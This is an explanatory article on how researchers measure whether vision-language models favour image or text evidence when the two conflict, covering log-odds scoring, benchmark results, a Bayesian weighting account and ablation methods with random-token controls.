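# Finding Which Parts of a Prompt Make a Multimodal Model Favour Text or Image Evidence

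## How a multimodal model receives text and images, and how its preference is measured

A vision-language model is a language model that accepts images as well as text. It can answer a question about a photograph and a written description given in the same prompt. The wider term "multimodal model" also covers models that accept audio. The image and the text usually agree, but a caption may belong to another photograph, or a user may misremember which method performed best in a chart. The prompt then contains evidence for two incompatible answers, and the model often gives the answer supported by either the image or the text alone.

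Researchers recreate this situation with conflict prompts, in which the image and the text evidence support different answers. Text evidence is a caption, description or passage that supports an answer, and it excludes the question and the instructions. In a simple example from *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (Barua, Mahowald and Rudman, 2026), the question is "What color is the sky?", the image shows a clear blue sky, and the passage describes the sky as overcast and gray. A model's tendency to give the image-supported or the text-supported answer on such prompts is its modality preference. A single run shows only whether the model answers "blue" or "gray". To find out which part of the prompt influenced the answer, researchers change one part, hold the rest fixed and check whether the model's preference shifts. Their conclusions depend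 on how the parts enter the model and how they score the shift.

### From a picture and a caption to one row of tokens

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up each token in a table to get a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Images have no entries in that table, so most models use a second network, the vision encoder, to convert pixels into vectors. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (Neo, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps for LLaVA 1.5, a popular open model. The software crops the image to a square, resizes it and divides it into 576 patches. The encoder, CLIP, which was trained to give matching images and captions similar vectors, produces one vector per patch. A small adapter network then maps the patch vectors into the space of the language model's token vectors. The resulting 576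 vectors, called image tokens, join the text tokens in one sequence. They are the same length as word vectors but don't correspond to words. An experimenter can delete the word "gray" from a caption, but the blue of a sky is spread across the image tokens for every patch of sky.

Newer models keep this outline but change the details. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), Qwen3-VL compresses each two-by-two block of visual features into one token. It also takes features from three depths of the vision encoder and adds them to the vectors inside the first three layers of the language model. Picture content can therefore still reach those layers if an experimenter overwrites the image tokens only at the language model's input. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives upper limits between 70 and 1,120 tokens per image, while a one-sentence caption may have fifteen. Removing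 the whole image therefore changes much more of the input than removing the whole caption, which complicates direct comparison of the two.

Marker tokens label the stretches of the sequence. *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models* (Hua, Yun and Pavlick, 2026) lists Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 and Gemma 3 among the models whose software wraps the image tokens in an opening and a closing image tag. LLaVA 1.5, InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision have no such tags. The paper's prompts mark the text with the ordinary word "Caption:". An image placeholder in a prompt template is not a marker in this sense, because it is replaced before the model processes the sequence. In DiffusionGemma, for example, image features replace the placeholder (*DiffusionGemma Technical Report*, 2026).

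Besides markers, the token vectors themselves differ between image and text. Hua and colleagues compared these vectors before the first layer of the language model, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. The average similarity was 0.21 between two tokens of the same kind and 0.02 between an image token and a text token. A linear classifier told the two kinds apart without error in every model they tested.

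For the sky question, the sequence might consist of an instruction, the tagged image tokens, "Caption:", the passage, the question, and a marker that opens the model's turn. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) use this kind of arrangement in *Same Evidence, Different Judgments*. They put the instruction before both sources and the question after them so that they can swap the sources without changing anything else.

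### Attention, and why the order of the parts matters

The vectors now pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in the smaller version of LLaVA 1.5. Each layer updates the vector at every position by addition:

new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

The feed-forward part processes each position separately, and only attention carries information between positions. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues build their analysis on this fact in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*. For each position, attention computes weights over the positions available to it and mixes their content in those proportions.

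Most of these language models are causal decoders, in which each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. A mask enforces this by adding 0 to the raw attention score that position *i* assigns to position *j* if *j* ≤ *i*, and minus infinity if *j* > *i*. The model then converts the scores into weights, which gives every later position a weight of exactly zero.

Under this rule, when a conflict prompt gives the image, then the passage, then the question, the passage tokens can take up content from the image, and the question tokens can take up content from both. The image tokens are unaffected by the text that follows. Liu, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Representations inside the Language Model*, rely on this when they treat the model's stored image vectors as purely visual. They also show that text before the image changes those vectors. Abhinandan, Galeotti and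 colleagues (2026), in *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, measured this change in Qwen3-VL against a baseline of the image alone. With the question after the image, the image vectors kept an average cosine similarity of 0.91 to the baseline, and the small difference came from the system message at the start of the prompt. With the question first, the average fell to 0.86, and to 0.62 in the most affected patches. Moving a caption from after the image to before it therefore changes both the caption's distance from the answer and the content of the image tokens.

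The model produces its answer from the last position. In the LLaVA models that Zhang and colleagues examined, with the image first, image content moved into the question tokens in the lower and middle layers, and from there to the last position. If other models work similarly, intervening on the image positions in a late layer may be too late, because the relevant content has already moved to other positions. After the last layer, the model multiplies the last position's vector by a matrix to get one number, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into next-token probabilities, which add up to 1. For the sky prompt, the probabilities of interest are those of "blue" and "gray".

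Some models relax the causal rule. *From Drop-off to Recovery* (2026) points out that under strict causal attention, the first image token cannot attend to the other image tokens. In Gemma 3, tokens within an image can attend to one another but not to a later question, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). PaliGemma and the encoder of T5Gemma 2 let all parts of the input attend to one another. In those two models, a caption can alter the image tokens whether it comes before or after them, so arguments based on order do not apply. Qwen3.5 also departs from the standard design but remains causal, so the order rule still holds. *Ovis-Embedding* (2026) describes it as having three layers of linear attention, a variant that needs less compute, for every layer of full attention.

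### Three sources that can produce the same answer

A model can also answer from prior knowledge, which it learned in training, without using any evidence in the prompt. In the sky example, most people would guess "blue" without looking, and a language model may well do the same. A model that answers "blue" on the conflict prompt may therefore have used the picture, or may have given the most common answer. Prior knowledge is almost no help in another example from Barua and colleagues, a question about an invoice number for which the scanned page shows 100001 and the passage gives 52479.

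Studies often merge these sources, partly because "relying on text" is ambiguous. It can mean following the caption in the prompt or answering from patterns the model learned from text in training. The two have different remedies, and experimenters should test different parts of the prompt for each. Removing a caption, for example, leaves the model's prior knowledge intact and gives it more influence on the answer.

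Running the model with some of the sources missing can separate them. Barua and colleagues score the same two answers in four contexts: the question alone, with the passage, with the image, and with both. The single-source runs also check that the sources really conflict, by showing whether each one alone favours its intended answer. Across the four models they tested, the passage did so in 92 to 96 per cent of examples, but the image in only 69 to 91 per cent. Where the image alone fails, the model may have misread it, or the image may be ambiguous, so a text-supported answer is weak evidence of preference. Li and colleagues used a stricter check for one of their comparisons, keeping only the 807 examples that the model answered correctly from each source alone.

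### The log-odds score

The standard measure compares the probabilities of the two answers:

score = ln [ P(image-supported answer) / P(text-supported answer) ]

A positive score means that the model favours the image, a negative score means that it favours the text, and zero means that the two answers are equally likely. Li and colleagues use this convention. Barua and colleagues divide in the opposite order, so a positive number in their paper means that the model favours the text.

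Suppose that on the sky prompt a model gives "blue" a probability of 0.2 and "gray" a probability of 0.6, with the remaining 0.2 spread over other words. The score is ln(0.2/0.6) = −1.10. Now an experimenter removes the word "gray" from the passage, and the probabilities change to 0.5 and 0.3. The new score is ln(0.5/0.3) = +0.51. The effect of the intervention is the difference between the two scores:

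0.51 − (−1.10) = 1.61

The odds of "blue" over "gray" rose from 1/3 to 5/3, a fivefold increase, and 1.61 is the natural logarithm of 5. The score crossed zero, so the preferred answer changed from "gray" to "blue". If the score had started at −4, the same effect would have left "gray" as the preferred answer, and a researcher who only counted answers would have recorded no effect.

Scores from the four contexts also show roughly where a preference comes from. The figures below are again invented to fit the example.

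| What the prompt contains | Score |
|---|---|
| Question only | +1.5 |
| Question and image | +4.0 |
| Question and passage | −3.6 |
| Question, image and passage | −1.1 |

Prior knowledge contributes +1.5. The image adds 4.0 − 1.5 = +2.5, and the passage adds −3.6 − 1.5 = −5.1. If the contributions simply add up, the full prompt should score 1.5 + 2.5 − 5.1 = −1.1, and it does. Real models fit this sum less closely, and Barua and colleagues got much better predictions when they let each model weight the two kinds of evidence differently. The weighted sum accounted for 69 to 86 per cent of the variation in scores, compared with 48 to 72 per cent for the plain sum. On undistorted inputs, the passages supplied 1.4 to 3.8 times as much evidence as the images, presumably because a passage states its answer outright. Qwen3.5-4B gave visual evidence more weight on all three datasets but still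 leaned towards the text on one of them, so a model can favour the text without giving text evidence more weight.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain why a logarithmic score is preferable to a plain probability. For single-token answers, the score equals the difference between the two answers' logits, because the softmax's common denominator cancels. Contributions from different parts of a model add up, at least roughly, on this scale but not on the probability scale, where adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

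The score's most serious weakness for intervention studies is that a change in either answer's probability can move it. In the example, the rise of "blue" from 0.2 to 0.5 contributes 0.92 and the fall of "gray" from 0.6 to 0.3 contributes 0.69. An intervention that only damaged the model, lowering both probabilities to 0.01, would bring the score to zero. This would register as an effect of 1.10 in favour of the image, even though the model had become no better at using it. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two answers separately. Another problem is that the model may prefer a third answer. *Grounding on Request* (2026) allows for this by counting image-supported answers, text-supported answers and answers that match neither.

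The score also depends on the exact wording of the candidate answers. Barua and colleagues found that Gemma 3 would write "No" but gave almost no probability to "no". In a check on 90 examples, the median combined probability of the two candidate answers, at the first token where they differed, was about 3 in 100 million. Starting the model's reply with "The answer is" raised it to 0.595. Without that step, the score would have compared two strings that the model was very unlikely to produce. For answers of several tokens, they averaged the log-probability over the tokens so that long answers were not penalised for their length.

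Barua and colleagues tested how well the score predicts what a model writes. They let the models reason before choosing, and discarded cases in which the choice changed with the order of the options. The choice agreed with the sign of the score 75 to 82 per cent of the time, rising to 82 to 94 per cent for the third of cases with the largest scores. The score is therefore good enough for comparing conditions, but less reliable for predicting single answers when it is near zero. *Which Source Wins?* (2026) reports generated answers as well as a likelihood-based score, which is safer than reporting the score alone.

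### Removing, copying and controlling

Deleting "gray" from the passage is an input intervention, which means deliberately changing one part of the prompt, or its token vectors before the first layer, while keeping the rest fixed. It is also an ablation, which means removing part of the input or model, or replacing it with something uninformative, to see what changes. The choice of uninformative replacement can affect the result. In the invented figures, deleting "gray" moved the score to +0.51, but leaving out the whole passage would have moved it to +4.0. The remaining words, including "overcast", still favour the text-supported answer.

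Deleting any word might disrupt the model's processing, so an effect of 1.61 does not yet show that the meaning of "gray" mattered. A random-token control measures this disruption by ablating the same number of randomly chosen tokens, or by replacing the target with random content. In a similar comparison on images, Neo and colleagues overwrote about 33 image tokens on and around an object with an average vector. LLaVA 1.5 then failed to mention the object in 72 per cent of the descriptions that had previously included it, compared with 2 per cent when they overwrote 40 random image tokens. Such a difference supports a claim of localisation, which is that a behaviour depends causally on a particular part of the prompt or the model.

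Activation patching instead replaces a part with informative content, by copying internal activations (the vectors inside the layers) from a run on one prompt into a run on another. The experimenter then measures how the answer changes. If the two prompts differ only in whether the passage describes a gray or a blue sky, the copied activations change that property without changing the language, topic or question.

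A part is necessary for an answer if disabling it makes the answer disappear. It is sufficient if it produces that answer when supplied in a prompt that otherwise gives a different one. Neither property implies the other, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with logic gates. If an output requires both A and B, removing either one destroys it, but restoring only one does not bring it back. A brand name in a caption may work this way if the model splits it into several tokens and needs every token. If either A or B is enough, restoring one brings the output back, but removing one changes nothing. For example, if a caption calls the sky gray twice, removing one mention may not change the answer, and an experimenter who tested the mentions one at a time would wrongly conclude that the model used neither.

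## Experiments that set an image against a text

### Text dominance and its exceptions

The best-known result of these experiments is that models tend to follow the text. In *Words or Vision*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested ten models on 5,500 questions about photographs, scanned documents, mathematical figures and web pages. For a question about a photograph, GPT-4o wrote one description that supported the correct answer and another, similar in structure, that supported a wrong one. Either description was enough to answer the question without the image. A sentence before the description warned the model being tested that the text might contain errors.

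Deng and colleagues recorded what each model answered from the image alone and from the text alone, and kept the questions on which these two answers differed. Their text preference ratio counts the answers that match the text-only answer and divides them by the answers that match either one. With misleading descriptions of photographs, six of the models gave these results:

| Model | Accuracy without a description (%) | Accuracy with a misleading description (%) | Text preference ratio (%) |
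|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 66.9 | 68.2 | 9.6 |
| GPT-4o | 78.4 | 70.8 | 27.1 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 85.5 | 50.8 | 29.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.8 | 51.6 | 52.4 |
| Claude Haiku | 50.1 | 25.5 | 82.7 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 79.5 | 28.7 | 85.5 |

Qwen2-VL-7B lost 35 points of accuracy although its ratio was fairly low. The ratio leaves out answers that match neither source, which may partly explain this mismatch. On the web pages, the misleading text was a false brand name in the page's code. GPT-4o followed it in fewer than 1 per cent of conflicts, and the open model Molmo-7B-D followed it in 60 per cent.

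Deng and colleagues call this pattern "blind faith in text". Instructions did little to reduce it. Asking Qwen2-VL-7B to focus on the image instead of the text lowered its average ratio only from 16.8 to 14.2 per cent. They suspect that training is the cause, because these models start from language models trained on far more plain text than text paired with images. Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, some of them with misleading text, raised LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy under misleading descriptions from 29 to 71 per cent. This shows that training can change the preference, but it doesn't establish what caused it.

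The design also gives the text an advantage, since each description states its answer outright. A high ratio could mean that the model favours text in general, or only that the text was clearer than the image.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Steering Modality Preferences in Multi-modal LLMs*, tried to remove this imbalance with MC², a benchmark of 2,000 conflicts. They tested weak models on each question with the image alone and with the text alone, and kept the conflicts in which those models understood both sources. Three annotators checked every sample. All the models in the main test scored above 95 per cent when given either source alone. Each question offers two answers, and they discard a response if the model changes its choice when the answers swap places.

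Most of the 20 models still favoured the text. LLaVA-1.5-7B gave the image-supported answer in only 13.4 per cent of the conflicts where it gave either source's answer. Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 leaned towards the image, and the share of image-supported answers rose with model size in all five model families compared. Matching the two sources for accuracy does not fully match them for strength, because a model can answer correctly from both and still be much surer of one.

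Whether a model favours text or image evidence depends as much on the task as on the model. Pezeshkpour, Aminnaseri and Hruschka (2025), in *Mixed Signals*, altered the text in five sets of problems by rule or by hand and tested five models. They subtracted the percentage of text-supported answers from the percentage of image-supported ones, so a positive score means the model favoured the image. GPT-4o scored +52 on deciding whether two points in a graph were connected, +42 on finding the roots of a polynomial, and −65 on deciding whether a function was convex. Across all models and tasks, scores range from +56.8 to −74.4 in the preprint, while the published abstract gives a lower end of −85.1.

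Some of these preferences are sensible, such as GPT-4o's use of the plot to find polynomial roots. The plots marked the roots in red, and the model read them correctly 99 per cent of the time, against 35 per cent when it had only the formula. But accuracy cannot explain why GPT-4o strongly favoured the formula when judging convexity, since it scored 94 per cent from the formula and 92.5 per cent from the plot. Pezeshkpour and colleagues also found that models tended to switch from text to image as problems became harder, for instance when a graph had more edges.

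A fixed preference for one modality cannot explain the results, because the same model can favour the text in one experiment and the image in another. LLaVA-OneVision chose the image-supported answer in about a quarter of the decided cases in a sample from MC², but *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* (Hua, Yun and Pavlick, 2025) found it biased towards the image when asked to report one source. Qwen2.5-VL leaned towards the image on MC², but *Beyond Modality Preference* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that a Qwen2.5 model gave 33 per cent image-supported and 55 per cent text-supported answers. In *Grounding on Request*, Qwen3.5-4B followed the image in 70 per cent of conflicts on one benchmark and 16 per cent on another.

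### Weakening one source step by step

A clean image paired with a clean text gives only one measurement per prompt, so researchers damage one source in steps and leave the other alone to obtain a curve. Barua and colleagues blurred images at six levels and replaced words in the passage at six levels, from none to all. They combined these to make 36 versions of each of their 2,765 conflicts. The average preference moved smoothly towards whichever source remained readable. The rate differed by dataset. On scanned documents, the mildest blur was enough to move Qwen3.5-4B from the image-supported to the text-supported answer, probably because blur destroys small print first.

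*Which Source Wins?* tests whether models react equally to damaged images and damaged text. Its arithmetic prompts pair a picture of one written problem with the text of another, and its 229 chart prompts pair a chart with a report that gives a different figure. Five of six open models reacted more to damaged text on the arithmetic prompts, but all six reacted more to damaged images on the chart prompts. For Idefics3-8B, heavy damage moved the median score per answer token by 4.8 for text and 0.75 for images on the larger arithmetic set, and by 4.5 for text and 7.4 for images on the chart set. GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.5-Flash, judged by their written answers, also reacted more to damaged images on the chart prompts.

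Blur and garbled letters can't be measured on the same scale, so a stronger reaction may only mean that one source was damaged more. To correct for this, the paper measured each shift relative to the accuracy the model lost when given only the damaged source. The reversal remained, as it did when plain tables replaced the charts. The cause is still unclear because the two sets of prompts also differ in whether their sources address the same question. The chart and the report do, but the arithmetic sources pose separate problems.

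### Relative uncertainty and an inherent lean

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Modalities Conflict*, explain the shifts by how uncertain the model is about each source and by a preference for one source that remains when the uncertainties are balanced. They generated simple scenes, such as a red square, and paired each with a text that implied another colour. They could make the image harder to interpret by shrinking or partly covering the square and adding other shapes, and the text harder by replacing a plain "blue" with a comparison to a morpho butterfly's wings.

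They measured uncertainty by the entropy of the model's answer when it had only one source:

H = −Σ p(y) ln p(y)

The sum runs over every token y in the vocabulary. Entropy is zero if the model puts all its probability on one word, and 0.69 if it divides the probability equally between two. The relative uncertainty of a conflict prompt is then

ΔH = 2 (H_text − H_image) / (H_text + H_image)

If the entropy is 0.4 for the text and 1.2 for the image, ΔH is 2 × (−0.8) / 1.6 = −1. ΔH ranges from −2 to +2, and negative values mean the model is more certain of the text than of the image.

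Zhang, Wang and colleagues plotted the share of text-supported answers against ΔH for conflicts that the model could solve from either source. In all six models, the share fell steadily as the text became more uncertain relative to the image. The curves crossed 50 per cent at different values of ΔH, and the researchers use this balance point to measure a model's inherent preference for text or image. The Qwen models had negative balance points, so they favoured the image unless the text was clearly less uncertain. The LLaVA models had balance points near or above zero.

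Given this separation, a count of image-supported answers does not by itself measure a model's lean towards the image. Qwen2-VL gave more such answers than Qwen2.5-VL, even though Qwen2.5-VL had the stronger lean. Qwen2-VL was better at reading these particular images, so the image was the easier source for more of its prompts.

The formula depends only on the ratio of the two entropies, so values of 0.01 and 0.03 give the same ΔH as 0.5 and 1.5, although the model is nearly certain in the first case and quite unsure in the second. When the researchers split the data by total entropy, both halves showed the falling curve, but the balance points in the less certain half were closer to zero. The model's lean therefore varies somewhat with total entropy. The smooth curve over many prompts also doesn't show that each preference changes gradually, because abrupt changes at a different point for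 each prompt could average out to the same shape.

*When Modalities Conflict* also uses the logit lens, which converts each layer's vector into a provisional answer, to count how often that answer switches between the two candidates across layers. In LLaVA-1.6-7B, it switched 1.43 times on average near the balance point and 0.71 times elsewhere. The researchers regard these oscillations as the cause of the model's indecision. The data fit a weaker explanation equally well, which is that small changes from layer to layer often reverse the order of two candidates with almost equal scores. Reading out the layers without altering them cannot distinguish between these explanations.

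### A Bayesian account of the same shifts

Barua and colleagues work with the log-odds score itself. Bayes' rule says that the log-odds of two answers after seeing some evidence equal the log-odds before, plus the logarithm of how much more probable the evidence is under one answer than under the other. If the image and the passage are independent pieces of evidence once the answer is given, the second term splits into a sum. Barua and colleagues then allow the model to give each part too much or too little weight. With positive values favouring the image, their formula is

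score = π + w_image × e_image + w_text × e_text

Here π is the question-only score, and e_image and e_text are the amounts that the image and the passage each add to it on their own. The two weights are the only free parameters, and Barua and colleagues fit them once for each model and dataset.

The invented sky example has π = 1.5, e_image = 2.5 and e_text = −5.1. If both weights are 0.8, the score is 1.5 + 2.0 − 4.1 = −0.6, and the model answers "gray" even though it weights the two sources equally. If the text weight drops to 0.5, the score is 1.5 + 2.0 − 2.55 = 0.95, and the answer becomes "blue".

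To test the formula, Barua and colleagues fitted the weights on prompts with at most one damaged source and predicted the scores of new prompts in which both were damaged. The weighted sum explained 69 to 86 per cent of the variation in these scores, compared with 45 to 61 per cent for a rule that follows whichever source gives the more decisive score on its own. This counts against the idea that models simply pick the more confident source. Letting the effect of one source depend on the strength of the other added at most a tenth of a percentage point.

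The weights also worked for other kinds of damage. Barua and colleagues blacked out pixels instead of blurring them, and rewrote passages to support their answer less and less while remaining fluent. The original weights predicted the new scores to within about two percentage points of newly fitted weights. The fluent rewrites matter because random word replacement also makes a passage visibly corrupt, and a model might discount it for that alone.

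On this account, much of the models' apparent preference for text comes from stronger text evidence. Gemma 3 leaned towards the text, but its text weight was only 0.96 to 1.27 times its image weight. For Qwen3.5-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash the ratio was 0.56 to 0.68, so both gave text less weight than images. Which source they favoured still depended on the dataset. After weighting, Qwen3.5-4B's average text contribution was 0.95 times its image contribution on scanned documents, so it favoured the image, and 1.94 times on real-world scenes, so it favoured the text.

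Barua and colleagues took their passages for two of the three datasets from Deng and colleagues, which makes the reinterpretation more convincing, but they did not test the same models. A model such as LLaVA-NeXT-7B, with a text preference ratio above 85 per cent, might overweight text as well as receive stronger evidence from it. Fitting the formula to its scores would show whether it does both.

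Good prediction does not make the models ideal observers. For a numerical estimate, such as a position on a ruler, the ideal rule weights each source in proportion to 1/σ², where σ² is the variance of the estimates from that source alone. *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (2025) sets out this rule for text and images. If estimates from the image have a standard deviation of 2 and those from the text have a standard deviation of 1, the image should get a weight of 0.2. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) compared six models with such an ideal. All six relied more on the image when the ideal weight was higher, but their mean image weights ranged from 0.01 to 0.49, against ideal values of 0.15 to 0.54. The two models that read the ruler worst fell furthest below their ideal weights, even though those weights already allow for their poor reading.

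### The sharp switch under blur

Pan and colleagues blurred images in three steps and gave them to a Qwen3 model, first alone and then with a conflicting text. Their results seem at first to contradict any gradual account.

| | Original | Blur 1 | Blur 2 | Blur 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image alone: correct answers (%) | 85.4 | 84.1 | 77.4 | 65.1 |
| Image and text: image-supported answers (%) | 47.3 | 40.0 | 14.1 | 3.2 |
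| Image and text: text-supported answers (%) | 42.2 | 49.3 | 74.0 | 84.7 |

At the strongest blur, the model could still answer about two thirds of the questions from the image alone, but it almost never gave the answer the image supported when a text contradicted that answer.

An additive rule can produce this pattern without any internal switch. Suppose blur lowers the image's contribution to the score from +4 to +2 and then to +1, while the text contributes a constant −3. Without the text, the score stays positive, so the model answers correctly every time. With the text, the scores are +1, −1 and −2, so the answer changes at the first increase in blur. Accuracy can therefore fall early when a competing text is present, even though image-only accuracy doesn't fall until the image evidence is nearly gone. The Qwen3 model was also almost evenly divided on the original images, so a modest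 shift could change many answers.

This explanation is plausible but unproven for Pan and colleagues' data, because the comparison gives the proportions of answers but not the scores behind them. Those scores would show whether the preference itself changed steadily or jumped.

### Checking that the answer follows the requested source

The experiments so far let the model choose which source to use. *Grounding on Request* tells it which one to use and then edits one source at a time. In its example, the image shows a purple frog, the caption says the frog is green, and the request is to use the image. The answer "purple" is correct, but the model might have reached it without using the image. The experimenters turn the frog in the image orange and ask again. A model that uses the image should now say "orange". If they instead change only the caption, it should still say "purple". Each new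 value differs from both the old one and the one in the other source, so the sources still conflict.

The paper calls the first test FLIP and the second STAY. Each score is the proportion of all items that the model answers correctly both before and after the edit, so neither can exceed ordinary accuracy. Averaged over three models and four benchmarks, accuracy with written requests to use the image was 0.56 but FLIP was only 0.37, so about a third of the initially correct answers did not follow the edited image. With requests to use the text, accuracy was 0.85 and FLIP was 0.78.

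A model may fail on FLIP because it cannot read the edited image rather than because it favours the caption. To test this, the researchers cropped frames from news videos to the region that contained the relevant evidence. With a written request, Qwen3.5-4B's FLIP score rose from 0.16 to 0.36, and every other model and method also improved. Part of the apparent preference for text is therefore difficulty in finding the visual evidence.

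The researchers also improved control by adding one new word to the vocabulary for "use the image" and training only its vector. The average FLIP score for image requests rose from 0.37 to 0.66. A single input vector can therefore redirect the model, but the paper makes claims only about behaviour and does not establish how the vector has this effect.

### Why a good fit leaves the internal process open

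The Bayesian formula describes how the scores depend on the inputs, but different internal processes could compute the same scores. Separate attention heads might carry image and text evidence to the last position, where their contributions add up. Alternatively, the question tokens might combine the two sources in early layers, and later layers might read out a single result that is close to a weighted sum. Both processes would fit the curves, but overwriting the image positions halfway through the model would affect them differently.

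More flexible curve-fitting is unlikely to separate them. Barua and colleagues gave a random forest, which can represent almost any relationship, the same three inputs as their formula, and it explained at most 1.5 percentage points more of the variation than the formula did. Much of the unexplained variation must therefore depend on something the single-source scores do not capture.

Graded damage also doesn't show which tokens carried the evidence, because blur alters image tokens across the whole picture and word replacement changes the passage at random. The fitted weights also include the effects of anything that stays constant across the prompts. Barua and colleagues always put the image first, then the passage, then the question, so a high text weight could come from the way the model treats text, from the passage's position next to the question, or from both.

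## Removing or replacing parts of the prompt, with random tokens as a control

To find which tokens influence an answer, researchers overwrite one part of the prompt and compare the effect with that of making the same change elsewhere in the prompt. Every replacement also changes something besides the information the experimenter wants to remove, and published studies differ mainly in how well they account for this.

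### The procedure

An ablation with a random control takes six steps:

1. Choose a target span, such as the word "gray" in the passage or the image tokens that cover the sky.
2. Choose an uninformative replacement.
3. Overwrite the target, keeping the length of the prompt and the position of every other token fixed.
4. Record the change in the log-odds score.
5. Do the same to randomly chosen spans of equal size, using several random seeds.
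6. Compare the target's effect with the random effects.

In the sky example, removing "gray" moved the score from −1.10 to +0.51, an effect of 1.61. Suppose that overwriting "gray" has the same effect, and that overwriting other words in the passage moves the score by 0.40 on average. The effect specific to "gray" is then 1.61 − 0.40 = 1.21. Overwriting a word typically multiplies the odds of "blue" relative to "gray" by about 1.5, and overwriting "gray" itself multiplies them by a further 3.4.

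The spread of the random effects matters as well as their average. If five random words have effects of 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7, the target's effect is well outside their range. If they have effects of −1.5, −0.2, 0.3, 1.2 and 2.2, the average is still 0.40, but the effect of "gray" is no longer unusual. A simple test is to rank the target among the random spans by effect. If the target were just another random span, it would rank above all N of them with probability 1/(N + 1), which is 1 in 6 for five spans and 1 in 100 for 99. Three random seeds, a common choice, can give a good average over thousands of prompts but provide little information about any single prompt.

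The choice of random spans also affects the measured effect. If the target is "gray", one of the random words may be "overcast", and removing it moves the score too because both words support the same answer. Subtracting the random average then understates the target's effect. Random words from the instructions would avoid this, but they sit in a different part of the prompt. In images, an object covers a compact block of tokens, while random tokens are usually scattered, so each missing patch still has intact neighbours. A randomly placed block of the same shape is a stricter control.

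### Random positions and random content

The term "random-token control" covers two comparisons. Ablating random positions tests whether the target's location matters, while replacing the target with random tokens tests whether its content matters. In the second comparison, a large effect supports the claim that the model uses the content. If replacing "gray" with "Tuesday" left the score at −1.10, the model could not have been relying on the meaning of "gray".

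A large effect from random content is ambiguous, however. The model may have lost information it needed, or the strange input may have disrupted its processing. Zhang, Bigverdi and Krishna (2026) designed the Token Replacement Test in *Ablate-to-Validate* to separate these explanations. They applied it to "thought tokens", vectors that some vision-language models produce as a kind of visual scratchpad between reading an image and answering. The test keeps the prompt, the image and the number of tokens fixed and overwrites only the values of these vectors. One replacement is random numbers drawn to match the vectors' usual distribution. Putting the model's own vectors back checks that the procedure itself does no harm.

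The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of three existing systems, each on a different benchmark.

| Replacement | CoVT | Mirage | Mull-Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own vectors | 76.26 | 76.25 | 63.71 |
| Copies of the first vector | 76.26 | 75.75 | 63.71 |
| Plain random vectors | 21.39 | 74.75 | 63.86 |
| Matched random vectors | 74.65 | 76.25 | 63.29 |
| Zeros | 58.97 | 51.50 | 63.43 |

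Replacing CoVT's thought tokens with matched noise lowers its score by less than two points, so nearly all of the collapse under plain noise came from vectors on the wrong scale or otherwise unlike the usual ones. With plain noise as the only control, CoVT would seem to depend heavily on the content of those tokens. Mirage has the opposite weakness on this benchmark, losing 25 points with zeros but little with plain noise. An experimenter therefore can't assume that either replacement is neutral without trying others.

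The test can also detect content that a model does use. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B to produce depth information before judging which of several marked points was closest to the camera. When the model wrote this information as tokens from a fixed codebook, replacing them with random tokens lowered its accuracy from 71 to 51 per cent, and replacing them with tokens from the correct depth map raised it to 81 per cent. When it wrote continuous vectors instead, neither replacement changed accuracy by more than about 1.4 points. Testing correct content alongside the random control is useful because it shows whether the model could benefit from that part of the input at all.

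### What each replacement leaves uncontrolled

| Replacement | What changes besides the target's information |
|---|---|
| Deletion | Prompt length, the positions of later tokens, and the attention left for the rest |
| Zeros | Vector length, since real token vectors are not zero |
| Average token | Variety, since every overwritten position holds the same vector |
| Random vectors | Scale and direction, which may be unlike anything the model normally receives |
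| Matched random vectors | Any pattern that the matched statistics do not capture |
| Blank or noise image | Visible content, since black or speckle is also something to see |
| Unrelated text | Attention, and possibly a lean towards one answer |

Deleting a passage increases the attention weights on the remaining tokens, because the weights at each position add up to 1. If a passage receives 30 per cent of the attention at the last position, deleting it multiplies the weights of the remaining tokens by 1/0.7, or 1.43, assuming their raw scores stay the same. The image therefore gains influence even if the passage contained nothing relevant.

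Deleting a whole image has a larger effect. In *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) replaced images with written descriptions and asked LLaVA-1.5-7B the same questions. Its accuracy fell from 88.3 to 72.3 per cent, and the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy rose from 0.09 to 0.25. When they instead gave the model a new picture generated from each description, accuracy recovered to 84.4 per cent and the gap shrank to 0.15. The generated picture contained no more information about the original than the description did, so the lack of image tokens must have caused part of the damage. This is a particular problem for a log-odds score, because overconfidence makes the score more extreme.

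Question-only runs, used to estimate prior knowledge, have the same weakness. Kim and colleagues found that LLaVA answered 40 per cent of text-only exam questions correctly, compared with 54 per cent for Vicuna, the language model it was built on. LLaVA's further training may explain some of the difference, but a vision-language model without an image clearly does not behave like its original language model.

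Replacing tokens with an average vector keeps the number of tokens in the prompt the same and avoids the extreme values of plain noise. Neo and colleagues chose this method to preserve the typical length of image-token vectors. But an average is usually shorter than the vectors it is made from, because their differences in direction cancel out. Hua and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of 0.21 between tokens of the same kind. If many vectors of length 1 have that similarity, their average has a length of about √0.21, or 0.46. The average is longer if the vectors are more similar.

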